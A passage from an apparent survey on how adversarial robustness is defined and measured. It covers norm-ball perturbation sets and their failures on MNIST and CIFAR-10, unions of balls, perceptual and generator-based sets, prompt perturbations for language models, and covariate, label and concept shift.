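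For l-0 changes, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 successes in 100, but this may be slightly too high. They also count 34 images that kept their original class and 18 without a consensus, which leaves at most 48 successes. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 in their text.

One test used a model that a verifier had proved keeps the correct label on 87% of MNIST test images under any l-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that radius, the model gave the original digit's label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%.

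The proof was valid. It showed that the model's answer stays equal to the original label throughout the ball, which is the "constant in the ball" condition of Gourdeau and colleagues. The model fails their "exact in the ball" condition, which requires the answer to match the true class throughout the ball. If the handmade images are typical, 88% of test digits have an image of another class within 0.4. Since 87% of test digits are certified, at least 75% must then be both certified and misclassified somewhere in the certified ball.

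Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that robust training makes this problem worse. On the successful l-infinity examples at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained to withstand changes of that size never did. This comparison is weak support because only 21 of 100 examples were successful, so 33% is about seven images. In the 2019 version, the undefended network also scored 0%. Better support comes from a series of networks trained at different radii, in which agreement with people fell as the radius grew.

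A model can be this stable and still do well on ordinary test images. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so this step barely reduces accuracy, and it makes the classifier robust to l-infinity changes of nearly 0.5. But if someone draws a new stroke at brightness 0.4 on the black background, a person sees it as part of the digit, while the classifier erases it before classifying the image.

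A model may also rely on a feature that happens to match the class in the dataset. Suppose the true class depends only on the sign of x₁, which is always +0.5 or −0.5, while x₂ is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in 99% of the data. A classifier that uses only x₂ is right on 99% of inputs and withstands any l-infinity change of up to 0.99. But the true class can change once x₁ moves by 0.5. MNIST digits are centred and upright, and according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8.

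MNIST was the only dataset on which models of the time were robust at such large radii. For larger images, Tramèr and colleagues rely on examples from other researchers. An l-infinity change of 16/255 can make a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and a change of 32/255 can move CIFAR-10 images from one class towards another. None of these experiments shows people changing their answers at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The inclusion error is therefore well established for MNIST at 0.3 and 0.4, but there is much less reason to worry about it at the benchmark's own radius.

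### One radius for every input

Part of the inclusion error comes from using the same ε for every input. Suppose all inputs come in pairs, one of each class, 0.2 apart, with the pairs far from each other. At ε = 0.09, a classifier that switches class halfway between the two members of each pair is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. At ε = 0.21, each ball contains the other member of the pair, so the same classifier is still perfectly accurate but has a robust accuracy of 0%. A classifier that gives an input's label to its whole ball must misclassify the other member of the pair. The highest possible robust accuracy is therefore 50%, and any classifier that reaches it misclassifies half of the inputs.

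Chowdhury (2021), in *Novel Examination of Interpretable Surrogates and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, proves that this can happen even when the classes form well-separated clusters. If the radius is only slightly too large, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one may disagree on half of the probability mass, so a learning method that approaches one as the data grow cannot approach the other. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* calls the usual condition "an overcorrection towards smoothness" and proposes that a model's output should change as the true answer changes.

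A locally adaptive radius is smaller where the classes are close together. The rule in the following example, half the distance to the nearest input of another class, is only one possibility:

| Input | Class | Nearest input of another class | Adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | B | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5.0 | B | 1.0 or 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 9.0 | A | 5.0 | 2.0 |

No classifier can meet the robustness requirement at both 1.0 and 1.2 if the radius is fixed at 0.5. Fixing it at 0.1 makes the requirement very weak at 5.0 and 9.0. With adaptive radii, one classifier can meet the requirement at all four inputs.

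Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that whether a change of class is justified depends on the process that generates the data, so the radius should depend on it too. They also propose adding altered copies of each training input within that input's own radius. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest training example, they prove that the error with these copies added still approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows, provided that each input has only one correct class.

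Adaptive radii make results harder to compare. Robust accuracy at 8/255 means the same thing for every model on a dataset, but robust accuracy at adaptive radii also depends on how someone estimated the radii. The data may also be a poor guide to the right radii. In the MNIST sample that Risse and colleagues examined, the closest images of different classes were 0.88 apart in l-infinity, so the rule in the table would give every image in the sample a radius of at least half that, 0.44. But people changed their answers on 88% of the handmade images at 0.4. The dataset lacks the images that would have revealed this problem, because people don't write digits in faint grey on top of other digits.

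Sharif and colleagues also considered separate thresholds for each image, and noted that without a good automatic method, people might have to check every one.

Even with the right radius for each image, a norm ball has the wrong shape. Jacobsen and colleagues altered a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. One change, of l-2 size 24.3, was almost imperceptible, and the other, of size 23.2, replaced the tennis ball with a strawberry. Any l-2 ball around the photograph that contains the harmless change also contains the strawberry, so every radius either leaves out the harmless change or wrongly includes the strawberry.

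A better distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues show that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original classification task. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image correctly, since each new image would be closest to the example of its own class.

### Attackers without a distance limit

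Gilmer and colleagues object to the norm ball for a different reason. Many papers justify it by security, but real attackers are seldom limited to small changes. They sort attackers by what they can submit:

- *A change that nobody can notice.* The attacker receives an input and has to return something indistinguishable from it. They looked for a real system under this kind of threat and found no compelling example.
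- *Any change that preserves the content.* Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind.
- *Any input that looks innocent.* A person whom a face-recognition system is supposed to keep out can wear any disguise that the guards don't notice.
- *Any input with a certain payload.* A spam email has to carry the advertisement and malware has to run, but neither has to resemble an earlier email or program.
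- *Any input at all.* A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show it whatever works.

The favourite example in the literature, a stop sign with subtle alterations that fool a self-driving car, does not fit the norm-ball rules either. An attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which is easier and works against any detector. Signs also fall in the wind, so the car must handle a missing sign anyway.

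A well-known MNIST network had resisted every published attack within an l-infinity radius of 0.3, but its accuracy fell to 0% when only background pixels were altered and the digit stayed readable. Drawing a single random line across the image also caused errors, with a median of six attempts needed to find one.

An attacker who can choose the starting image may not have to change it. The attacker can submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Robust training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. The current RobustBench leader on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.32% of unchanged images, so an attacker needs about 16 attempts on average. The attack takes about 19 attempts against an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy, which Salvatore and colleagues used for comparison.

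In a separate passage, Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with the others about how to weigh the two kinds of error. He argues that for security, the number of errors matters less than how easy they are to find and repeat. The errors that a simple gradient attack finds make up a vanishingly small part of the input space, yet an attacker can produce them at will. He concludes that developers should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose a model accordingly, since it is unrealistic to assume that attackers are never present or always present.

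The same calculation for current CIFAR-10 models favours the robust one. Let p be the share of inputs that come from an attacker who stays within 8/255. The ordinary network is right on 94.78% of the other inputs and on none of the attacker's. The leading robust model is right on 93.68% and, at best, 73.71%. The two have the same overall accuracy when

(1 − p) × 94.78 = (1 − p) × 93.68 + p × 73.71

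which gives p of about 1.5%. If attackers account for more than that, the robust model is the better choice. In 2018 Goodfellow's example of a defended network needed attackers to be present at least 7.1% of the time. This supports the robust model only against attackers who keep to the ball, though, and whether such attackers exist is exactly what the other authors doubt.

Goodfellow also defends research on small changes as basic research that may reveal how networks work and later help security. Gilmer and colleagues accept work with such aims, as long as it doesn't claim to secure a real system. Their critique is persuasive about security, but it doesn't show that norm balls are useless, because a network that fails under invisible noise has some defect even if no attacker would bother to exploit it.

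### "Exponential misalignment"

The experiments above date from 2017 to 2020, and models have since become much more robust inside the ball. In a preprint of March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues examine whether models also classify images more as people do. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and adjust it step by step until the network's probability for the class, say "cat", passes that threshold.

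They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, the ratio is 2. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is about 1.4, because one direction dominates.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, but about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently recognise exponentially more images as cats than people do. They call this gap *exponential misalignment*. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, had the same problem. Its manifolds for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters each filled more than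 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

This would explain why adversarial examples are so common. If the images that a network calls "cat" extend in almost every direction, nearly any picture of a dog is close to one of them. In a simplified model where the manifold is an ellipsoid in a random position, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the full 3,072.

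The results partly support the use of norm balls. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy at 8/255 had lower-dimensional manifolds, although nobody had trained them for that. For the most robust networks, a few samples even looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. The ball test therefore seems to measure something broader than resistance to tiny changes.

Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, some 25 times that of photographs, and most of their samples looked like noise. A norm-ball test cannot detect this, because a typical noise image is at least 16 away in l-2 from any photograph, while the balls around the test images have a radius of at most 1.74. A network could therefore have a robust accuracy of 100% and still classify static as a cat with complete confidence. This matters little for a phone's photo album, which will rarely contain static,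 but it matters for an automatic filter, because someone trying to get past it can submit any image.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The sampling starts from noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny adjustment, so its samples remain almost pure noise and their dimension stays near the maximum. A robust network needs a larger adjustment, which leaves less of the noise. Some of the correlation between robustness and dimension may therefore come from the sampling method. The study also compares all the images a network assigns to a class with only photographs of that class. People recognise cats in drawings and through heavy static, so the set of images people would call a cat is probably much larger than the set of cat photographs.

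## Perturbation sets other than norm balls

The definition of local robustness works for any perturbation set S(x), so many researchers have kept it and replaced the norm ball. For images, there are four main replacements:

| Perturbation set | S(x) | How to test whether x′ belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Union of balls | S₁(x) ∪ … ∪ Sₙ(x) | compute each distance; one within its limit is enough |
| Parameterised transformation | { T(x, θ) : θ in Θ } | search for a θ that turns x into x′ |
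| Perceptual ball | { x′ : ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε } | run both images through a network and compare |
| Generated set | { g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε } | search for a z that produces x′, or something close to it |

Here T is a transformation such as rotation, and θ is its parameter, such as the angle of rotation. The list φ(x) contains the internal values that a neural network computes from x. The generator g is a network that turns x and a short list of numbers z into a changed version of x.

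It is easy to test whether an input belongs to a union or a perceptual ball. For the other two sets, producing members is easier than recognising them. Attackers mainly need to produce members, but checking whether a guarantee covers a particular photograph requires testing whether the photograph is in the set.

### Unions of balls

A model is locally robust at an input for a union of perturbation sets exactly when it is locally robust there for every set in the union. Over a test sample, the share of inputs on which it is robust to each set only bounds the share on which it is robust to the union. If a model withstands l-infinity changes on 71% of test images and l-1 changes on 66%, it withstands both on between 37% and 66%.

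Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, used three balls for CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l-2 and 12 in l-1. None contains another. For example, changing all 3,072 numbers by 0.03 stays inside the l-infinity ball but has an l-2 size of 1.66 and an l-1 size of 92. Changing a single number by 0.5 stays inside the l-2 and l-1 balls but far outside the l-infinity ball. They measured these robust accuracies:

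| Trained against | Unchanged images | l-infinity | l-2 | l-1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l-2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| All three | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The last network's result for the union is only one point below its lowest single-ball result, so nearly all the images that fail in l-2 or l-1 also fail in l-infinity.

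For some pairs of perturbation sets, no model can be robust to both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple task with two classes, +1 and −1. One feature usually equals the class, and many others are random numbers whose means are shifted slightly towards it. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 times the class and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time.

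An attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 can shift this sum by 400, which is enough to reverse its mean, but can hardly affect the strong feature. An attacker with an l-1 budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can shift the sum by only 2. A classifier can resist the first attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the second by relying on the sum. But no classifier has a lower average error rate over the two attacks than one that always gives the same answer.

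The conflict is less extreme on real images. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained separate networks for each kind of change, which reached 71.0% accuracy against l-infinity changes and 66.2% against l-1 changes. If there were no conflict, a single network could have withstood both on at most 66.2% of images. The best single network reached 61.1%.

A union also leaves out combinations of changes. An image rotated by 15 degrees and then altered by 2/255 per pixel value is neither a pure rotation nor inside a small l-infinity ball around the original. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a share β of the permitted rotation and shift with a share 1 − β of the permitted noise. These combined attacks lowered the accuracy of networks trained for the union from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

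Mixing two norms matters much less. If the worst l-1 change lowers a linear classifier's score by a and the worst l-infinity change lowers it by b, a mixture with weight β on the l-1 change lowers it by at most βa + (1 − β)b, which never exceeds the larger of a and b. On CIFAR-10, mixing l-1 and l-infinity changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) also cites Croce and Hein, who derive guarantees for every l-p norm from guarantees for l-1 and l-infinity.

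### Rotations and other parameterised changes

For rotations by up to 5 degrees, the set is

S(x) = { rotate(x, θ) : −5° ≤ θ ≤ 5° }

Image rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so a program can search it almost exhaustively. Testing every half degree across a 10-degree range takes 21 images. Even if the model assigns all 21 to the same class, its prediction could change at an untested angle such as 3.2 degrees, so a proof of robustness has to cover all the angles in between.

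The set also depends on how the program rotates an image. It has to estimate brightness values between the original pixels and fill the empty corners, usually with black. Tramèr and Boneh point out that black corners show that the image was rotated. On CIFAR-10, a system could use a rotation-resistant network when it detects black corners and a noise-resistant network otherwise. This would work well against rotation and noise attacks applied separately, but it would not help with photos from a tilted camera, which have no black corners.

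Other transformations have many more parameters. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced several for photographs. One warps the image by moving each pixel a limited distance, with neighbouring pixels moving in similar directions. Another changes the frequency values that the JPEG format stores in place of pixels. Others add fog or snowflakes whose details an attacker chooses. Light snow with flakes chosen by an attacker caused more errors than heavy random snow, so a model that makes few errors on random snow may still not meet the worst-case definition of robustness.

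Such simulations are also incomplete. For example, simulated snow consists only of flakes in front of the scene, but real snow also covers road markings and changes the light.

### Distances that imitate human vision

Ideally, S(x) might contain every image that people cannot tell apart from x. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) defines this set with a true perceptual distance, which nobody can compute efficiently, and then replaces that distance with a learned one called LPIPS. LPIPS is computed by running both images through an image-recognition network, rescaling the internal values from its layers, and taking the l-2 distance between the two sets of values. The set is therefore still an l-2 ball, but in the network's internal values instead of the pixels.

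In a test of the LPIPS distance, people saw 2,800 pairs of images, one image after the other for a second each, and said whether the two were the same. The pairs came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. Even when computed with a network with random weights, the distance matched people's answers better than the l-2 distance between pixels did. These correlations compare averages over many images, so LPIPS may still be wrong about individual ones.

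The set leaves out changes that are visible but harmless, such as a sticker on a wall behind the object. The definition is also partly circular, because it uses a distance learned by one network to help determine whether another network is robust.

The problem is worst when the distance is computed from the internal values of the classifier being tested, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the *self-bounded* version. As a simplified example, suppose a change of size ε in those values can reduce the lead of the classifier's top score by at most 1. The classifier is then guaranteed to be robust wherever its lead exceeds 1. If invisible noise changes the internal values by more than ε, the noisy image is outside S(x) and does not count as a failure, even if the classifier gets it wrong. A very fragile classifier could therefore pass the test because noise changes its internal values so much.

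Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this in their final tests by computing the distance with AlexNet, an older network, for every classifier. That makes the results comparable, but AlexNet's distances can be wrong too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) started with 12,227 cases in which people had unanimously judged one of two distorted images to be closer to a reference. They made tiny changes to that image until the other one had the smaller distance to the reference. All the distances they studied, including LPIPS, were vulnerable. An invisible change can therefore push an image out of S(x), even though the set is supposed to contain all invisible changes.

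*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a perceptual distance with a provable limit on how much it can change when an image is perturbed within an l-2 ball of pixel values. The guarantee therefore still depends on a norm ball, although the perceptual distance is meant to address the problems with norm balls.

### Sets that a generator produces

Some changes are easier to photograph than to describe. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator on pairs of images, one of which is a changed version of the other. After training, S(x) consists of everything that the generator makes from x when z has length ε or less. They propose two tests of a generated set:

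- *Necessary subset:* for a real changed image, the set contains something close to it.
- *Sufficient likelihood:* a random z is reasonably likely to produce something close to it.

The first test detects missing images but not wrongly included ones, so a set of all possible images would pass it. The second test partly guards against this, because a set that spreads its probability over too many images scores badly. Neither test checks whether the generated images still belong to the original class. "Close" also usually means a small squared difference between pixels, the kind of distance that generated sets were meant to replace.

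For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter trained the generator on 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital damage. They set ε at 3.9, large enough to cover half of the real examples. At this radius, an ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 17.8%. Training for l-infinity robustness raised this to 50.7%, and training on the generated set raised it to 66.1%. In another experiment, they used photographs of about a thousand scenes under 25 lighting conditions, because nobody has a simple formula for such changes in lighting.

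*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach to proofs. It joins the generator to the classifier, so that z is the input and the predicted class is the output. Proving that the class stays right for every z of length δ or less is then an ordinary norm-ball problem. The main difficulty is that most image generators end in smooth, S-shaped functions, which verifiers could previously approximate only loosely. Wu and colleagues start with a rough approximation and refine it wherever it produces a false counterexample.

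*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark based on this work. A generator slants handwritten digits, and the verifier must prove that an MNIST classifier labels every generated version correctly.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the value of such a proof depends on the quality of the generator. When a proof fails, someone can look at the counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. But if the generator never produces heavy snow, a successful proof will not reveal that omission. The same δ can also allow very different amounts of change for different images or generators, so certified radii are hard to compare.

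Even a good generator rarely reproduces a real photograph exactly. If the closest image it can generate is 0.5 away in l-2 distance, a proof about generated images alone does not cover the photograph. One way to cover it is to prove that the classifier is also robust in an l-2 ball of radius 0.5 around every generated image.

### Whether robustness carries over

Robustness to a set always carries over to its subsets. For sets that overlap only partly, researchers have to measure it. Laidlaw and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks against an l-infinity radius of 8/255, an l-2 radius of 1, warping and recolouring. The last column gives the result of their strongest perceptual attack:

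| Trained against | Unchanged images | l-infinity | l-2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
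| Perceptual changes | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Robustness to l-infinity changes carried over well to recolouring but hardly at all to warping. The perceptually trained network did best against the union of the four attacks, although it was trained on none of them. However, it lost a lot of accuracy on unperturbed images. It also classified fewer than 10% of images correctly under the perceptual attack, so it is far from robust to the set it was trained for.

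Kang and colleagues measured transfer with a score that compares a model's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy that training against the same attack achieves. For six strengths of the attack, it is

100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies)

If these sums are 180 and 300, the score is 60. The scores were averaged over six attacks that were not part of training, including warping, fog and snow. An ordinary network scored 14.0 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

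As the radius used in l-infinity training rose from 1 to 4 brightness steps, the average score rose from 30.7 to 42.3. At 32 steps the average was only 31.8, although the score against l-infinity attacks had risen from 72.1 at 4 steps to 88.1. Training for l-2 robustness gave the best average in these comparisons, 50.7. Choosing a model by its l-infinity score alone can therefore favor one that does worse on average against other attacks.

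Some recent work uses purification, in which a generative model is used to try to remove harmful changes from an image before it is classified. In *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a system tuned for l-infinity changes had a robust accuracy of 73.57% on CIFAR-10 at an l-2 radius of 1 and 65.11% at an l-1 radius of 12. The l-2 result is much higher than the 33.3% for Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptually trained network at the same radius, but the attacks were different. Both of these "unseen" perturbation sets are also still norm balls.

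*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) also finds that purification carries over to other norms better than training on adversarial examples does. When the norm stayed the same and only the attack method changed, adversarial training carried over better. High figures for purification may therefore partly reflect attacks that are poorly suited to breaking it.

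*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses a wider test, with 23 types of perturbation on six datasets. But all the perturbations are synthetic, and the paper's authors accept that a gap remains between them and real-world conditions.

### Prompts in place of images

A language model receives a text, called a prompt, and writes an answer. Text has no equivalent of a tiny change in brightness, so researchers need other ways to decide which prompts belong in S(x):

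| Perturbation set | Members | What decides membership |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | texts at most k single-character changes away | a simple program |
| Synonym substitution | texts with some words replaced by listed synonyms | the list |
| Paraphrase | texts with the same meaning | a person or another model |
| Embedding region | points near the vector that represents x | the model that computes the vectors |

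Edit distance is precise but a poor measure of similarity in meaning. "You may now stop taking the tablets" is one letter away from "You may not stop taking the tablets". "It's fine to come off the pills" means roughly the same as the first sentence but is dozens of edits away. An edit-distance ball therefore has the same problem as a norm ball, and in this example even a radius of one edit includes a sentence with the opposite meaning.

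Synonym lists avoid some of these errors, and the sets they produce are finite. If each of ten words has four synonyms, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions of the sentence. But whether two words are synonyms depends on the context. "Chilly" can replace "cold" in a sentence about the weather but not in "I have a cold". Synonym lists also exclude changes in word order.

Paraphrase is the perturbation closest to what most users care about, but no formula defines it. Two people may disagree about whether "Is this drug safe?" and "Does this drug have side effects?" ask the same thing. Small changes in meaning also add up, so a paraphrase of a paraphrase may no longer mean the same thing as the original.

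An embedding model turns a text into a vector, ideally so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. This makes norm balls and boxes possible again. One VNN-COMP benchmark that Brix and colleagues describe, safeNLP, works this way. Its two small classifiers each sort sentences into two classes. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers:

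1. made variants by changing characters and words, and had a language model called Vicuna reword whole sentences;
2. turned all the variants into vectors of 30 numbers;
3. drew the smallest box that contains them all.

The verifier then has to prove that the classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box. The box contains infinitely many points, most of which probably correspond to no sentence. It may also contain sentences with another meaning. For example, if two variants lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box includes (0, 1), even if the sentence there means something else. A new paraphrase can fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The method is also more circular than it is for images, because one model generates the variants and another maps them to points. The proof covers only the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters.

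### When an answer counts as unchanged

For a classifier of texts, local robustness still means the same class for every prompt in S(x). Open-ended answers need a different condition, because "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are different texts but equally good answers. There are two natural choices for a prompt x and a model that always gives the same answer f(x) to the same prompt:

- *Consistency:* for every x′ in S(x), f(x′) means the same as f(x).
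- *Acceptability:* for every x′ in S(x), f(x′) is an acceptable answer to x′.

Consistency and acceptability correspond to an unchanged class and a correct class in classification. A model that answers "Sydney" however someone asks for Australia's capital is consistent, but its answer is never acceptable. Consistency is too strict a requirement for a request to write a poem, because two good poems need not mean the same thing.

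Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The acceptability condition can then require that, for every x′ in S(x), the probability of an acceptable answer is at least a threshold q, such as 0.99. This is still a worst-case condition on the prompts, because the probability is taken only over the answers.

Sample robustness, the share of prompts in a test set that meet the chosen condition, can be very different from the share of acceptable answers. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of each of 100 prompts, and 950 of the 1,000 answers are acceptable. The model passed every test on 95% of the prompts if the 50 unacceptable answers all come from five prompts, but on only 50% if they come from 50 different prompts. Both percentages are upper bounds, because an eleventh version might have failed.

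Testers also need a way to judge the answers, and they often use another language model because people are slow and expensive. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) compares six automatic judges of harmful answers on 100 prompts and responses, using the majority vote of three experts as the standard. Such checks are essential because small errors add up. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of acceptable answers, independently, a model that gives only acceptable answers passes all ten versions of a prompt only 82% of the time. A judge that is too lenient makes a model look more robust than it is.

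Which answers count as acceptable depends partly on policy. Robey also describes a benchmark of 100 kinds of request that a model should refuse, in ten categories that the benchmark's designers chose with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. A company with other rules could reasonably count some answers to these requests as acceptable.

Javier Rando and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that security problems for language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older image problems. They seem right about the definitions. In a norm-ball test, the radius and the label define a failure in advance. With language models, two research groups may disagree about which prompts belong in the set and which answers count as failures.

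The definition is especially unsuited to deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Someone who wants a forbidden answer does not have to preserve the meaning of any earlier prompt, so there is no original input x from which to define S(x). The relevant requirement is that no prompt produces a forbidden answer, which is a condition on all inputs.

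## Robustness to distribution shift

Every perturbation set described so far contains changed versions of an input x. When a hospital starts using a model, its images show different patients and come from different machines than those in the test set, so none of them is a changed version of a test image. We can therefore compare only the model's overall performance on the two sets of images.

Let P be the distribution that produced the test data and Q the distribution met in use, and write acc_P(f) and acc_Q(f) for the model's accuracy under each. For a stated family of distributions and a tolerance τ, f is robust to distribution shift if

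acc_P(f) − acc_Q(f) ≤ τ  for every Q in the family

The family may be a short list, such as the distributions of images from several X-ray scanners, or it may be every distribution within some distance of P, which the next section covers. Anyone claiming that a model is robust has to name the family, because almost any model does badly under some distribution.

Like robust accuracy, accuracy under Q is an average, so it can hide failures on a small group.

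### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of images X and diagnoses Y splits into two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

The common types of shift differ in which factor changes. The examples below are for a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays:

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), how common each image is | P(Y \| X), the diagnosis that goes with an image | a new scanner produces darker images |
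| Label shift | P(Y), how common each diagnosis is | P(X \| Y), what sick and healthy lungs look like | in winter, 40% of patients have pneumonia, up from 10% |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X) | often P(X) | doctors start to count faint shadows as pneumonia |

Label shift can lower a model's overall accuracy even if its accuracy on each class stays the same. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of pneumonia patients and 95% of healthy patients. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, its overall accuracy is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 95% = 93.5%. If 40% have pneumonia, it falls to 89%.

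Under concept shift, the correct label changes for some inputs, so no fixed classifier can be right about those inputs both before and after the change. If a new diagnostic rule changes the diagnosis for 6% of images, a model that was right about all of those images is now wrong about all of them, because its output has stayed the same.

Real shifts often combine several types of shift. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms. In 2020 a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of the disease, but by the end of 2022 the virus had mutated and these symptoms were less common. They call this label shift, but it doesn't fit the strict definition because the symptoms of infected people changed too.

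Using a model can also cause a shift. If a hospital uses one to decide which patients to treat first, people who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, which changes the population the model is applied to. A developer can hardly list the resulting distribution Q before anyone has used the model.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, define shifts more finely. They choose some variables Z whose distribution stays fixed and others, W, whose distribution given Z may change. A shift replaces P(W | Z) with Q(W | Z) and leaves everything else unchanged. Covariate shift is the special case in which Z is empty and W contains all the inputs.

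A robustness test can let only part of the data distribution shift, such as how often doctors order a blood test for the same kinds of patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues searched medical data for the 60% of patients on whom a diagnostic model did worst. When any input could shift, this group had a very different age distribution. When only the ordering of tests could shift, the ages stayed the same, so the result showed the effect of the doctors' habits alone. The search can only use variation already in the data, so data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will do in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in the emergency department.

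### Harder data and effective robustness

Accuracy may fall under Q because the model relies on something that no longer holds, or because the new images are harder. The well-known test set ImageNet-A is deliberately hard. Its designers collected photographs and kept only those that the network ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs did little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Much of the initial drop therefore came from how the designers selected the images.

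For most of their tests, Taori and colleagues used images whose labels people had carefully reviewed. One such set is ImageNetV2, whose designers repeated the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. People classify the two sets about equally well, so the new images are not ambiguous. They could still be harder for neural networks, however, so the study also compares each model with other models. Its measure is *effective robustness*:

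ρ(f) = acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f))

Here β(a) is the accuracy under Q expected of an ordinary model with accuracy a under P. To find β, Taori and colleagues rescaled both accuracies and fitted a line to the results of 78 models trained in the standard way. If Q is harder for every model, β is lower and the extra difficulty cancels out.

Suppose that ordinary models with accuracies of 60%, 80% and 90% under P reach 40%, 64% and 80% under Q. Two other models fall, one from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The first has an effective robustness of 75 − 64 = +11 points. The second has an effective robustness of 76 − 80 = −4 points, even though it is slightly more accurate under Q.

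A training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy under both distributions. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the accuracy under Q with the method minus the accuracy under Q without it. A useful method should make both numbers positive.

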